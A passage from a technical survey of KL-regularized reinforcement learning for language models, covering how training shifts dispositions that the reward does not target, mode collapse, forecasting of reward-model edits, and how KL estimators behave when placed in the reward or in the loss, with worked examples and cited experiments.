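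Suppose the responses in the earlier example (a model that succeeds 20% of the time, with $\beta = 0.5$ and a reset after every step) also differ in tone. The checker still rewards only correctness.

| Response | Base model | One step | Two steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, formal | 5.0% | 16.2% | 23.3% | 25% |
| Right, casual | 15.0% | 48.7% | 69.9% | 75% |
| Wrong, formal | 40.0% | 17.6% | 3.4% | 0% |
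| Wrong, casual | 40.0% | 17.6% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Formal in total | 45.0% | 33.8% | 26.7% | 25% |

The share of formal answers falls by almost half, although formality isn't part of the reward. A quarter of right answers and half of wrong answers are formal, and these proportions never change. As wrong answers disappear, the overall share, which is a weighted average of the two, falls toward a quarter.

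### The covariance rule

To get the general rule, differentiate the logarithm of the policy with respect to $s$. The result is $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_s[r]$, so a response gains probability whenever its reward is above the current average. Biologists know this as the replicator equation. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if a response shows the disposition and 0 if not. Then

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_s[f] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[f\,(r - \mathbb{E}_s[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_s(f, r).$$

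A disposition's share changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward under the current policy.

For formality, the covariance starts at $0.05 - 0.45 \times 0.20 = -0.04$. If it stayed there, a step of $s = 2$ would lower formality's frequency by 8 percentage points. The actual drop is 11.2 points, because the covariance grows in magnitude as the success rate passes through 50%. With right-or-wrong rewards, the total change is exactly the gain in success rate times the difference between the disposition's frequency among right answers and its frequency among wrong answers, here $0.449 \times (0.25 - 0.50) = -0.112$. We can estimate both frequencies from the base model's samples before training.

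With many prompts, one has to compute the covariance within each prompt and then average across prompts, because the formula reweights each prompt's responses separately. If a model wrote formally on easy problems and casually on hard ones, formality would correlate with success in the pooled samples, but the exact step would not change how formally the model writes.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a version that holds for any update, not just an exact step. The change in a trait's average is the trait's covariance with $\omega$, the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. This covariance is the selection term of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. They call a trait a hitchhiker if training amplifies or suppresses it even though the reward does not target it.

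### How fast a costly habit fades

If a response with a habit scores $\Delta$ less reward than an otherwise identical response without it, then by the ratio formula its log-odds against the alternative fall by $s\Delta$.

With a fixed reference the fall is $\Delta/\beta$ and then stops. For $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, even odds become 0.90 to 1 and stay there however long the run lasts. With resets the log-odds fall by $\eta\Delta$ at every step, without limit. At the same settings the odds halve about every seven steps, and after 69 they are about 1 to 1000. A faint bias in a reward model, which a fixed reference nearly neutralizes, can therefore decide the outcome of a run with many resets. Two anchors put the limit at $\Delta/(\alpha\beta)$. (These laws assume that training optimizes the penalty correctly; some penalties placed in the loss give a different decay.)

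Formality in the four-response example does not fade like this, because it does not itself lower the reward. The log-odds of any yes-or-no disposition change at a rate equal to the average reward of responses that have it minus the average reward of those that don't. For formality this gap is $-0.16$ at the start and shrinks to zero as the wrong answers vanish, so formality never falls below 25%. A disposition that lowers reward even among right answers has no such floor. Predicting whether resets will eventually remove a disposition therefore requires knowing whether it lowers the reward itself or is only common in wrong answers.

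### A ceiling on KL for right-or-wrong rewards

In the limit of large $s$, the new policy under right-or-wrong rewards is the base model conditioned on success. If $p$ is the base success rate, each right answer ends with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)/p$ and each wrong answer with zero. Every response the new policy can produce is therefore $1/p$ times as likely as under the base model, so the reverse KL is $\log(1/p)$. At a base success rate of 20%, that is 1.61 nats.

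The KL keeps rising toward this limit as $s$ increases, because its derivative with respect to $s$ is $s$ times the variance of the reward. Exact steps cannot push the KL past the limit, whatever the $\beta$ or the number of resets. In the example, the KL is 0.47 nats after one step and 1.27 nats after two.

For a whole training set, the ceiling is the average of $\log(1/p)$ over prompts. Suppose the base model succeeds 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 5% of the time on the rest. The ceiling is again 1.61 nats. Calculating it from the overall success rate of 42.5% would incorrectly give 0.86 nats.

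More drift than this means that the run has left the exact path and has changed the proportions among responses with equal reward. Less drift does not prove that it stayed on the path. A sharper check splits the KL at the current success rate $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} + \text{(average KL within right and within wrong answers)}.$$

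Together, the first two terms are the KL at which the exact path reaches success rate $q$. The last term is zero on that path.

The check is uninformative for prompts the base model never solves, because the ceiling is then infinite, and the ceiling is unreliable when the success rate is estimated from a few samples. The KL must cover whole responses, not single tokens. The check also assumes that the reward takes only two values, so extra rewards for format or brevity break that assumption. A learned reward model scores almost every text differently, which usually makes the ceiling far too high to be useful.

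### The exact step as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for the exact step as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior over texts, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and the exact step is the posterior. They assume rewards are never positive, so that the likelihood is a probability. If $r$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$, the exact step is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. For an absolute rule, such as never cursing, the posterior gives violations zero probability and leaves the ratios between the probabilities of all other texts unchanged, as in the limit above.

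Korbak and colleagues use this to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring text, even with a perfect reward and complete exploration. Other methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution work about as well as the penalized objective, though they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues therefore attribute the method's success to matching a target rather than maximizing reward. On their view, fine-tuning can fail because the target is bad or because the model approximates a good target badly.

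The mathematics also applies beyond language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole trajectory and notes that the same proof is the standard justification for variational inference, a family of methods for approximating posteriors.

In Bayesian terms, resetting the anchor at each step counts the same evidence repeatedly. After $T$ steps, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood to the power $T$, as if $T$ independent observers had given the same verdict. This does no harm if the reward comes from a checker that is always right, but if it comes from a fallible model, repetition turns weak evidence into near certainty.

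Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little help in choosing hyperparameters. They also could not explain why, in earlier experiments, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. The exact path produces this pattern near its start. For small $s$, the gain in reward is about $s\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$ and the KL is about $\tfrac12 s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$, so the gain is about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{KL}}$. If rewards are normally distributed under the base model, the relation is exact for every $s$. Other kinds of training could produce the same curve, so the match doesn't show that those runs followed the exact path.

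*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but adds that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run at a chosen KL. Mirror descent makes this less surprising, because many small unpenalized steps also add up to an exponent, and stopping early limits its size.

### Whether the penalized optimum concentrates on few answers

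Korbak and colleagues say the penalty keeps a model's output diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that the optimum itself often lacks diversity, so a perfect optimizer would not help. One reason is that small differences in reward can greatly change the odds. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, a difference of 0.1 multiplies them by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$. The other reason is that, under the equal-reward rule, a rare right answer never gains on a common one.

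*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that the optimum gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model can produce. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but both are correct, because a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ is possible but would almost certainly never be sampled.

A better reply is that developers choose how concentrated the optimum is by setting $\beta$ and the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that two responses are equally likely at the optimum when one's advantage in reward equals $\beta$ times the other's advantage in reference log-probability. In one of their toy problems, the better of two good answers has a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of $-5.95$, while the other has 0.75 and $-4.05$. The optimal policy should switch to preferring the better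 answer as $\beta$ falls below $0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$, and their trained policy did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), builds this condition into the reward. It picks the good response $z$ that is most likely under the reference model, and gives every response $y$ above a quality threshold the reward $r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. The log term gives rarer responses a larger bonus, which cancels the reference model's preference and makes all good responses equally likely at the optimum. Since the target is uniform over texts rather than ideas, a method that can be worded in more ways still gets more total probability.

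MARA's gain was clear on one task and modest elsewhere. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests with a learned reward model and counted the distinct answers it gave in ten attempts. The base model averaged 4.01. Ordinary training with RLOO (a policy gradient method that uses the other samples' average reward as its baseline) gave 3.88, and MARA gave 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL. The standard errors are about 0.25, so ordinary training had not measurably reduced this kind of diversity. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found 6,834 high-scoring ones against 6,569 for the standard method, at the lower of two quality thresholds on one task.

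The clear case was a request for a random integer, either 1 or 2, with reward 1 for either answer in the right format. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on it with several values of $\beta$ and several seeds. Almost every ordinary run that learned the task ended up giving a single answer, while many MARA runs gave both about equally often. The exact optimum does not predict this collapse, because under the equal-reward rule the ratio of 1s to 2s among valid answers should have matched the base model's. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred. Some settled on 2, which is even harder to reconcile with the rule, since no exact step can reverse a preference between equally rewarded answers. The collapse must have come from the way gradient training approached the optimum.

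Other researchers look for the cause in the penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, say the type of divergence is important for preserving diversity and has been neglected. In the four-response example, a forward KL penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ gives 65% success and 34% formality, the same as reverse KL to the nearest percent. Any benefit from switching would therefore again have to come from the training path. *SAGE*, a method presented at ICML 2026, keeps the penalty but reshapes the reference model where the policy is uncertain. This can change the optimum, because the ratios among right answers follow those in the reference model.

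### Where gradient training leaves the exact path

Ordinary gradient ascent leaves the exact path because, unlike the natural gradient, it does not correct for how likely each response already is. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the effect for a policy with one free logit per outcome. Without a penalty, the log-ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate

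$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \pi(y_1)\,A(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\,A(y_2),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, the reward minus the current average. On the exact path the rate would be $A(y_1) - A(y_2)$, which is zero for equal rewards. Here the more likely of two right answers grows faster, and its lead speeds up its growth.

We can solve these equations for the four-response example. (With $w = e^{z}$ for a response with logit $z$, the difference $1/w_1 - 1/w_2$ between two equally rewarded responses stays constant.) Comparing the two paths at the same success rate gives:

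| Success rate | Formal on the exact path | Formal under ordinary gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 45% |
| 65% | 34% | 24% |
| 93% | 27% | 6% |
| Limit | 25% | 0% |

At 93% success, casual correct answers outnumber formal ones by 31 to 1, up from 3 to 1 in the base model. The KL is 1.44 nats, which is more than the 1.27 nats needed for 93% success but below the ceiling of 1.61, so the simple check would not detect the problem.

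Sinha and colleagues say collapse is inevitable when maximizing expected reward, which is true without a KL penalty, except for exact ties. With a KL penalty to a fixed reference, the gradient of the full objective vanishes only at the exact step, so a run that converged would return to the 3 to 1 ratio. Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's frequency among the samples for that prompt. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version covered all four.

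*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also finds that natural gradients give the replicator equation, while ordinary gradients still concentrate probability on the best answers but no longer conserve the ratios among their probabilities. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats GRPO as a replicator flow over a model's reasoning strategies, which in effect assumes natural gradients.

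The difference can affect even the best answer, whose probability never falls on the exact path because its reward is never below average. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt in which REINFORCE first makes the best answer exponentially rare, even though the gradients are exact and average reward keeps rising. A KL penalty to the base model does not prevent this. In longer runs on real tasks, models also lose strategies.

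### Forecasts tested on language models

The covariance rule passed a demanding test in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examined how a policy responds to a changed reward model. Near the exact optimum, a small change $\Delta r$ in the reward shifts the share of a feature $f$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r)/\beta$. Early in training, the same covariance is multiplied by roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, instead of by $1/\beta$.

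The researchers started with six policies, all based on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and already trained with 600 steps of reinforcement learning. They then retrained the reward model in eight versions that rewarded headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than before. A ninth version left these rewards unchanged, as a placebo. Before the 54 runs began, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy and computed the forecasts from the old and new scores.

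After 200 steps, the forecast had the right direction in all 20 cases where it had the same sign for all six policies. It explained 82% of the standardized change in headers and bold type, list markers, and length. A forecast from the value of each separate feature explained only 50%, mainly because it missed changes in length. A rule fixed in advance excluded two of the eight reward models from these figures because they led to runaway length. For real upgrades of the reward model, the covariance explained 66%, using the multiplier from the first experiment.

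The theory predicts the direction of the shift better than its size. With a fixed reference, the shift should level off at a height proportional to $1/\beta$. It leveled off at about half the predicted height, as if training had added 0.003 to 0.007 to the penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.005. The source of this extra regularization is unclear, so forecasting the size of the shift requires a multiplier fitted to earlier runs.

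Forecasts also become less reliable as training continues. Wang and colleagues used the same covariance to rank reward models by how much they would widen the gap between the trained reward and the scores of stronger judges. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted ranking closely matched the observed one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the order had reversed among the artificially edited models but not among the real upgrades. The rule applies to the covariance under the current policy, and the policy had changed by then.

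The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar forecast to model development. Its equation changes a behavior's logit by its current probability times its average advantage, which is the ordinary gradient rather than the exact step. With one constant fitted to a single run, predictions made from the model before reinforcement learning had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual reward gains in 318 runs. With the same constant, the equation also predicted whether a reward would amplify or suppress a misbehavior. A behavior's initial prevalence was informative, but prevalence could change dramatically during training, and adding the behavior's advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate.

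### Prompts outside training

The exact step treats each prompt separately, so dispositions on prompts that never appear in training should stay unchanged. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one can change its responses to others. If training on a prompt $x$ changes the weights by a small $\Delta\theta$, a disposition $f$ on another prompt $x'$ shifts by about $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot\mid x')}[f] \cdot \Delta\theta$. This shift depends on how the network represents the two prompts, which the base probabilities and rewards do not determine.

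Soubki and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and they rewarded only correct answers. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They tested the models on a fixed set of 512 questions with wrong suggestions. After 100 updates, the models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

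An exact step would have raised agreement where the suggestion was right and lowered it where it was wrong. If the model starts by guessing evenly among the options, the covariance between agreeing and being correct is $+0.19$ on a prompt with a right suggestion and $-0.06$ on one with a wrong suggestion. Averaged over prompts, this covariance is positive when suggestions are right more than a quarter of the time. The network seems to have learned something close to this average and applied it to every question, including those where agreeing is always wrong.

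The covariance estimates in this experiment closely tracked the measured rise in agreement, but they were not forecasts because calculating them required the updated model. Soubki and colleagues used the ratios between the probabilities that each updated model and its predecessor gave to the predecessor's responses on the test questions. The Price equation holds for these ratios whatever caused the update. A developer can use the same method to monitor a disposition, such as a readiness to refuse, on prompts outside training, but only after each update. Predicting the disposition from the base model would also require knowing how changes on the training prompts affect responses to other prompts.

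## Placing the penalty in the reward or in the loss

The survival rules assume that training follows the gradient of expected reward minus a reverse KL penalty. Training code can only estimate this penalty from sampled tokens. Developers either subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number (a reward-side penalty), as is usual with PPO, or add it to the loss and differentiate it (a loss-side penalty), as GRPO does. The same estimate can give different gradients in the two places, and therefore different target policies. With one combination of estimator and placement, the penalty has no effect on average, and with another it can drive the policy away from the reference model.

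### Three estimators of reverse KL

For a token $y$ sampled from the policy, let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. Training code mostly uses three estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020):

$$\text{K1} = -\log u, \qquad \text{K2} = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad \text{K3} = u - 1 - \log u.$$

K1 is the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and its average under the policy is the reverse KL. K3 adds the term $u - 1$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. The average of $u$ under the policy is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) = 1$, so the added term averages zero and K3 has the same average as K1. K2's average approximates the reverse KL when the two models are close.

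Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 0.9, and the reference model gives it 0.5.

| Sampled token | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (90% of samples) | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| B (10% of samples) | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually less noisy than K1. If the policy gave A a probability of 0.55, the standard deviation of K3 would be about 150 times smaller than that of K1. At 0.9 this advantage is gone, with standard deviations of 0.67 for K3 and 0.66 for K1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that the variance of K3 can be infinite when the two distributions differ enough. Their main objection is that training uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong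 gradient.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let $k$ be any of the estimators. The product rule splits the gradient of its average into two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,k\,\nabla\log\pi\,]}_{\text{score-function part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\nabla k\,]}_{\text{direct part}}.$$

The score-function part exists because changing the weights changes how often the policy samples each token, and the direct part exists because $\pi$ appears in the formula for $k$. A penalty in the reward keeps only the score-function part because the code treats the estimate as a constant, while a penalty in the loss keeps only the direct part because automatic differentiation does not differentiate through the sampling step.

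For K1 the direct part is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi]$, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. The score-function part is therefore the whole gradient, so K1-in-reward is correct. K1-in-loss adds only zero-mean noise that does not depend on the reference model.

For K3, the derivative at a sampled token is $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi$. The 1 averages out, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla \text{K3}] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

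This is the gradient of the forward KL, so K3-in-loss penalizes the opposite divergence from the one it estimates, as Tang and Munos (2025) pointed out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. They call the effect incidental because it comes entirely from the noise-reducing term $u-1$. Multiplying that term by a constant $c$ doesn't change the estimate's average, but it multiplies the gradient by $c$. K3-in-reward keeps the other part of the gradient, the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient.

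K2, by contrast, has the wrong average, but its derivative at a sampled token is $\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is exactly what K1-in-reward uses. K2-in-loss is therefore correct for a single token.

The next table gives the average gradient of each penalty with respect to the logit of token A, with the reference still at 0.5. A positive value means the penalty lowers the probability of A, back toward the reference.

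| Placement | Policy at 0.9 | Policy at 0.999 | Gradient followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1-in-reward | 0.198 | 0.007 | Reverse KL |
| K2-in-loss | 0.198 | 0.007 | Reverse KL |
| K1-in-loss | 0 | 0 | None |
| K3-in-loss | 0.400 | 0.499 | Forward KL |
| K3-in-reward | −0.202 | −0.492 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

When A's probability is 0.999, the gradient of the correct penalty almost vanishes, because a change in the logit hardly moves a probability so close to 1. The gradient of the reward shrinks for the same reason, so the penalty stays the right size relative to the reward. K3-in-loss makes the penalty's gradient too large. Suppose A earns 1 more reward than B and $\beta = 0.05$. The reward then raises A's logit with a gradient of 0.001. The correct penalty opposes it with a gradient of 0.0003, so A becomes even more likely. K3-in-loss opposes it with a gradient of 0.025, which lowers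 A's probability.

K3-in-reward sometimes pulls in the right direction, as it does weakly when a token's probability is 0.2 under the reference and 0.5 under the policy. But as the policy becomes confident in a token, the forward KL term outweighs the reverse KL term, and the penalty makes the policy even more confident, with nothing in the penalty to stop this once it starts.

### The cost of later tokens

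The KL for a whole response is the expected sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Write $\ell_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$ for the log ratio at position $t$. The gradient of the KL for the whole response is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

The choice of token $t$ affects the log ratios at every position $s \ge t$, because it changes which tokens can follow. K1-in-reward accounts for all of these log ratios if the algorithm credits each token with all later rewards as well as its own. K2-in-loss, computed token by token, keeps only the term $s = t$, which is the token's own log ratio.

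Liu and colleagues prove that K2-in-loss and K1-in-reward have the same gradient, but their proof treats the whole response as one action. It therefore applies to code that squares the log ratio of the complete response, but not to code that squares each token's log ratio and adds up the results. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues prove that loss-side token penalties generally omit the terms from later tokens, even when every sample comes from the current policy.

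A two-token example shows how much this can matter. The first token starts either an algebra or a geometry solution, each with probability 50% under the base model. The second token gives the answer, which is right 50% of the time after algebra and 10% after geometry. An exact step with $\beta = 0.05$ makes nearly every answer right and reduces geometry to 17%, because right answers keep the base model's 5 to 1 ratio of algebra to geometry. K2-in-loss on each token also makes nearly every answer right after either start. Both starts then earn the same reward, so the penalty on the first token holds geometry at 50%. That penalty doesn't include the much larger change to the second token that geometry required.

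A loss-side token penalty can therefore break the equal-reward rule for complete responses, although the rule still holds at each position. The penalty tends to preserve how often the base model begins each approach, while the exact step favors approaches at which the base model already succeeds. At $\beta = 0.5$ the two targets nearly agree, with geometry at 30% and 28%, so the difference matters mainly when the penalty is weak.

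### The target under forward KL

K3-in-loss has its own optimum, which we can derive for a single token. Maximize $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ with a multiplier $\Lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) + \beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - \Lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}.$$

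Tang and Munos confirmed on a toy problem with 100 actions that a policy trained with the K3 estimator in the loss approaches the forward KL optimum instead of the reverse KL optimum. As they increased the number of samples per update, the policy's distance to the forward KL optimum kept falling, while its distance to the reverse KL optimum leveled off.

Take a one-token answer, such as a multiple-choice letter, with reward 1 if it is right and a base success rate of 20%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the probabilities sum to one when

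$$\frac{0.01}{\Lambda-1} + \frac{0.04}{\Lambda} = 1,$$

which gives $\Lambda \approx 1.0104$. Wrong answers keep a total probability of about 4%. Under reverse KL the same $\beta$ divides their odds by $e^{20}$, which leaves about 8 in a billion.

More generally, $\Lambda$ is at most $\beta$ above the highest reward, so a response whose reward is $\Delta$ below the highest keeps at least $\beta/(\beta+\Delta)$ of its reference probability. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, its probability can fall by at most a factor of 21. A reverse KL penalty lets the probability fall exponentially with $\Delta$, so it would almost completely remove a habit that greatly reduces reward. Under K3-in-loss, the same habit should remain frequent enough for an ordinary test to detect. If the habit reduces reward by only a small amount compared with $\beta$, the two penalties give similar results.

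The floor applies to a fixed reference. If the reference is reset after the first step, the second step starts from the remaining 4% and reduces it by about the same factor, to 0.19%. A single step with half the penalty strength leaves 2.0%. The rule that $T$ exact steps equal one step at $\beta/T$ therefore fails under forward KL, and resets remove bad answers much faster than a weaker penalty with a fixed reference would.

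### Why rare samples weaken the pull

These predictions concern average gradients. In the two-token example at 0.999, nearly all of the 0.499 comes from samples of B, which appear once in a thousand draws and contribute about 499 each. If a batch contains five draws from this distribution, there is a 99.5% chance that none is B, in which case the estimated gradient is only 0.0005. The correct gradient also depends on samples of B, but each contributes only about 6.2.

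Long runs of samples therefore exert almost no pull, and then a single sample exerts an enormous one. Training code usually caps the size of the gradient, which removes most of that large pull. Liu and colleagues describe the same asymmetry with the coefficient $1-u$, which never exceeds 1 however far the policy rises above the reference, but grows in magnitude without limit as the policy falls below it. The correct coefficient, $-\log u$, keeps increasing in the first case and grows in magnitude only logarithmically in the second.

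So the predicted floor is more reliable for common responses than for rare ones. A model that gives wrong answers 4% of the time will sample them often enough to keep them at that rate. But if the base model gives some low-reward one-token response with a probability of 0.5%, then at $\beta = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 1$ its floor is about 1 in 4,200 samples. With 5 to 16 samples per prompt, training would rarely sample that response, and its probability could fall well below the floor before any sample raised it again.

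### Shah and colleagues' comparison of four placements

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) report the broadest experimental comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with the starting model as a fixed reference. They sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt, always from the current policy, and computed advantages with RLOO. They tested K1 and K3, but not K2, in the reward and in the loss at $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

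In a second set of experiments, the samples came from older policies. Large training systems often save time by generating responses while the model is being updated, so the responses lag several updates behind the model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates and $\beta = 0.005$. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a lag of 10.

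| Placement | Samples from the current policy | Samples from older policies |
|---|---|---|
| K1-in-reward | Stable | Stable |
| K3-in-loss | Stable | Stable |
| K1-in-loss | Unstable in several runs | Unstable |
| K3-in-reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |
| No penalty | Stable | Unstable |

The failures are what we would expect from the gradients. K3-in-reward can push a confident policy further from the reference, and training with it collapsed for both models. K1-in-loss should add noise but otherwise behave like no penalty. It destabilized Llama at every $\beta$ except 0.1 and Qwen at some values. Where Qwen remained stable, it performed much like a run without a penalty.

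When the samples come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the gradient of K1-in-loss no longer averages to zero. The penalty lowers the probability of every sampled token, which on average increases $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$ and so drives the current policy away from the one that generated the data. This may be why Shah and colleagues saw worse instability when they split each batch into several updates, although they do not give this explanation. K1-in-reward remained stable in that setting.

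For the two stable placements, they compared the final models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU benchmark. The science questions test whether training on mathematics damages or improves other abilities. K1-in-reward scored higher than K3-in-loss throughout. At $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gains were:

| Model | Mathematics | College science |
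|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

K1-in-reward also scored higher in the MATH run with older samples. Its advantage seems consistent, but the two models improved in different domains, so the results do not support the claim that a correct gradient mainly helps outside the training domain.

Shah and colleagues also put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores both parts of the gradient. In runs of 150 updates on Qwen2.5-7B at $\beta = 0.1$, K3 used this way gave the best scores on the science questions, while K1-in-reward gave the best in mathematics. All the correct combinations beat K3-in-loss. The improvement of K3 in both places over K3-in-loss is good evidence that the missing part of the gradient matters, because only the estimator's placement changes.

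It is less clear that K1-in-reward scores higher because it targets a better policy. At the same $\beta$, K3-in-loss pulls much harder on confident tokens, so the two penalties are not equally strong. Lower values of $\beta$ gave higher scores for both placements, so a smaller $\beta$ might have closed some of the gap for K3-in-loss. On a code-reasoning task with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the run without any penalty scored highest. Comparing the two placements at equal KL would separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its strength.

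Measurements on the Qwen checkpoints fit the theory. The forward KL to the base model stayed lower under K3-in-loss, as expected if the penalty acts on forward KL. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, stayed lower under K1-in-reward. Shah and colleagues note that neither difference directly explains the gap in test scores.

### Comparisons at low and high KL

Tang and Munos compared placements at equal KL, using Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. At $\beta = 0.001$, K3-in-loss and the correct gradient achieved about the same reward for a given distance from the reference. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy was still close enough to the reference for forward and reverse KL to be nearly equal, as the shared quadratic approximation predicts. K1-in-loss achieved the lowest reward at a given distance.

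The difference became large when the two models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimizing the reverse KL between them, with no other reward. K3-in-loss made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence. The divergence fell faster when the gradient included the effect on later tokens, and methods to lower the variance helped further. Distillation isolates the penalty's gradient, though it is a different task from reward training with a penalty. In this experiment, both the direction of the KL and the effect on later tokens clearly mattered.

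Liu and colleagues tested the loss-side estimators on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a strong penalty of $\beta = 0.5$. They used about 7,300 mathematics prompts and made one update per batch. Training with K1-in-loss was nearly indistinguishable from training with no penalty, and it did not show the instability that Shah and colleagues found in larger models. K2-in-loss kept the policy closer to the reference than K3-in-loss did, and rewards and response lengths were steadier.

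K2-in-loss also gave slightly higher entropy than K3-in-loss, whereas Shah and colleagues found lower entropy with K1-in-reward. These results need not conflict, because the penalty strengths and models differ and token-level K2 leaves out the penalty on later tokens, but they make it hard to tell which placement preserves more variety. Where stability is the main concern, Liu and colleagues suggest a penalty with a bounded coefficient, such as the squared-error penalty used for MiniMax-01. Its coefficient always lies between −1 and 1, but the penalty does not give the reverse KL gradient.

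### Adding the penalty before or after normalization

K1-in-reward can fail if the algorithm rescales rewards afterward. Yao and colleagues tried it with GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for each prompt and then divides by the standard deviation. Training collapsed on all three models they tested, Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues' runs on MATH used RLOO, which subtracts an average but does not divide. That difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

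The problem is clearest when every response to a prompt is right, because ordinary GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. If the code subtracts the KL estimate from the rewards before normalizing them, the only differences left are those in KL. Dividing by their standard deviation rescales them to a standard deviation of 1 and cancels $\beta$, so a $\beta$ of 0.001 produces the same advantages as a $\beta$ of 1.

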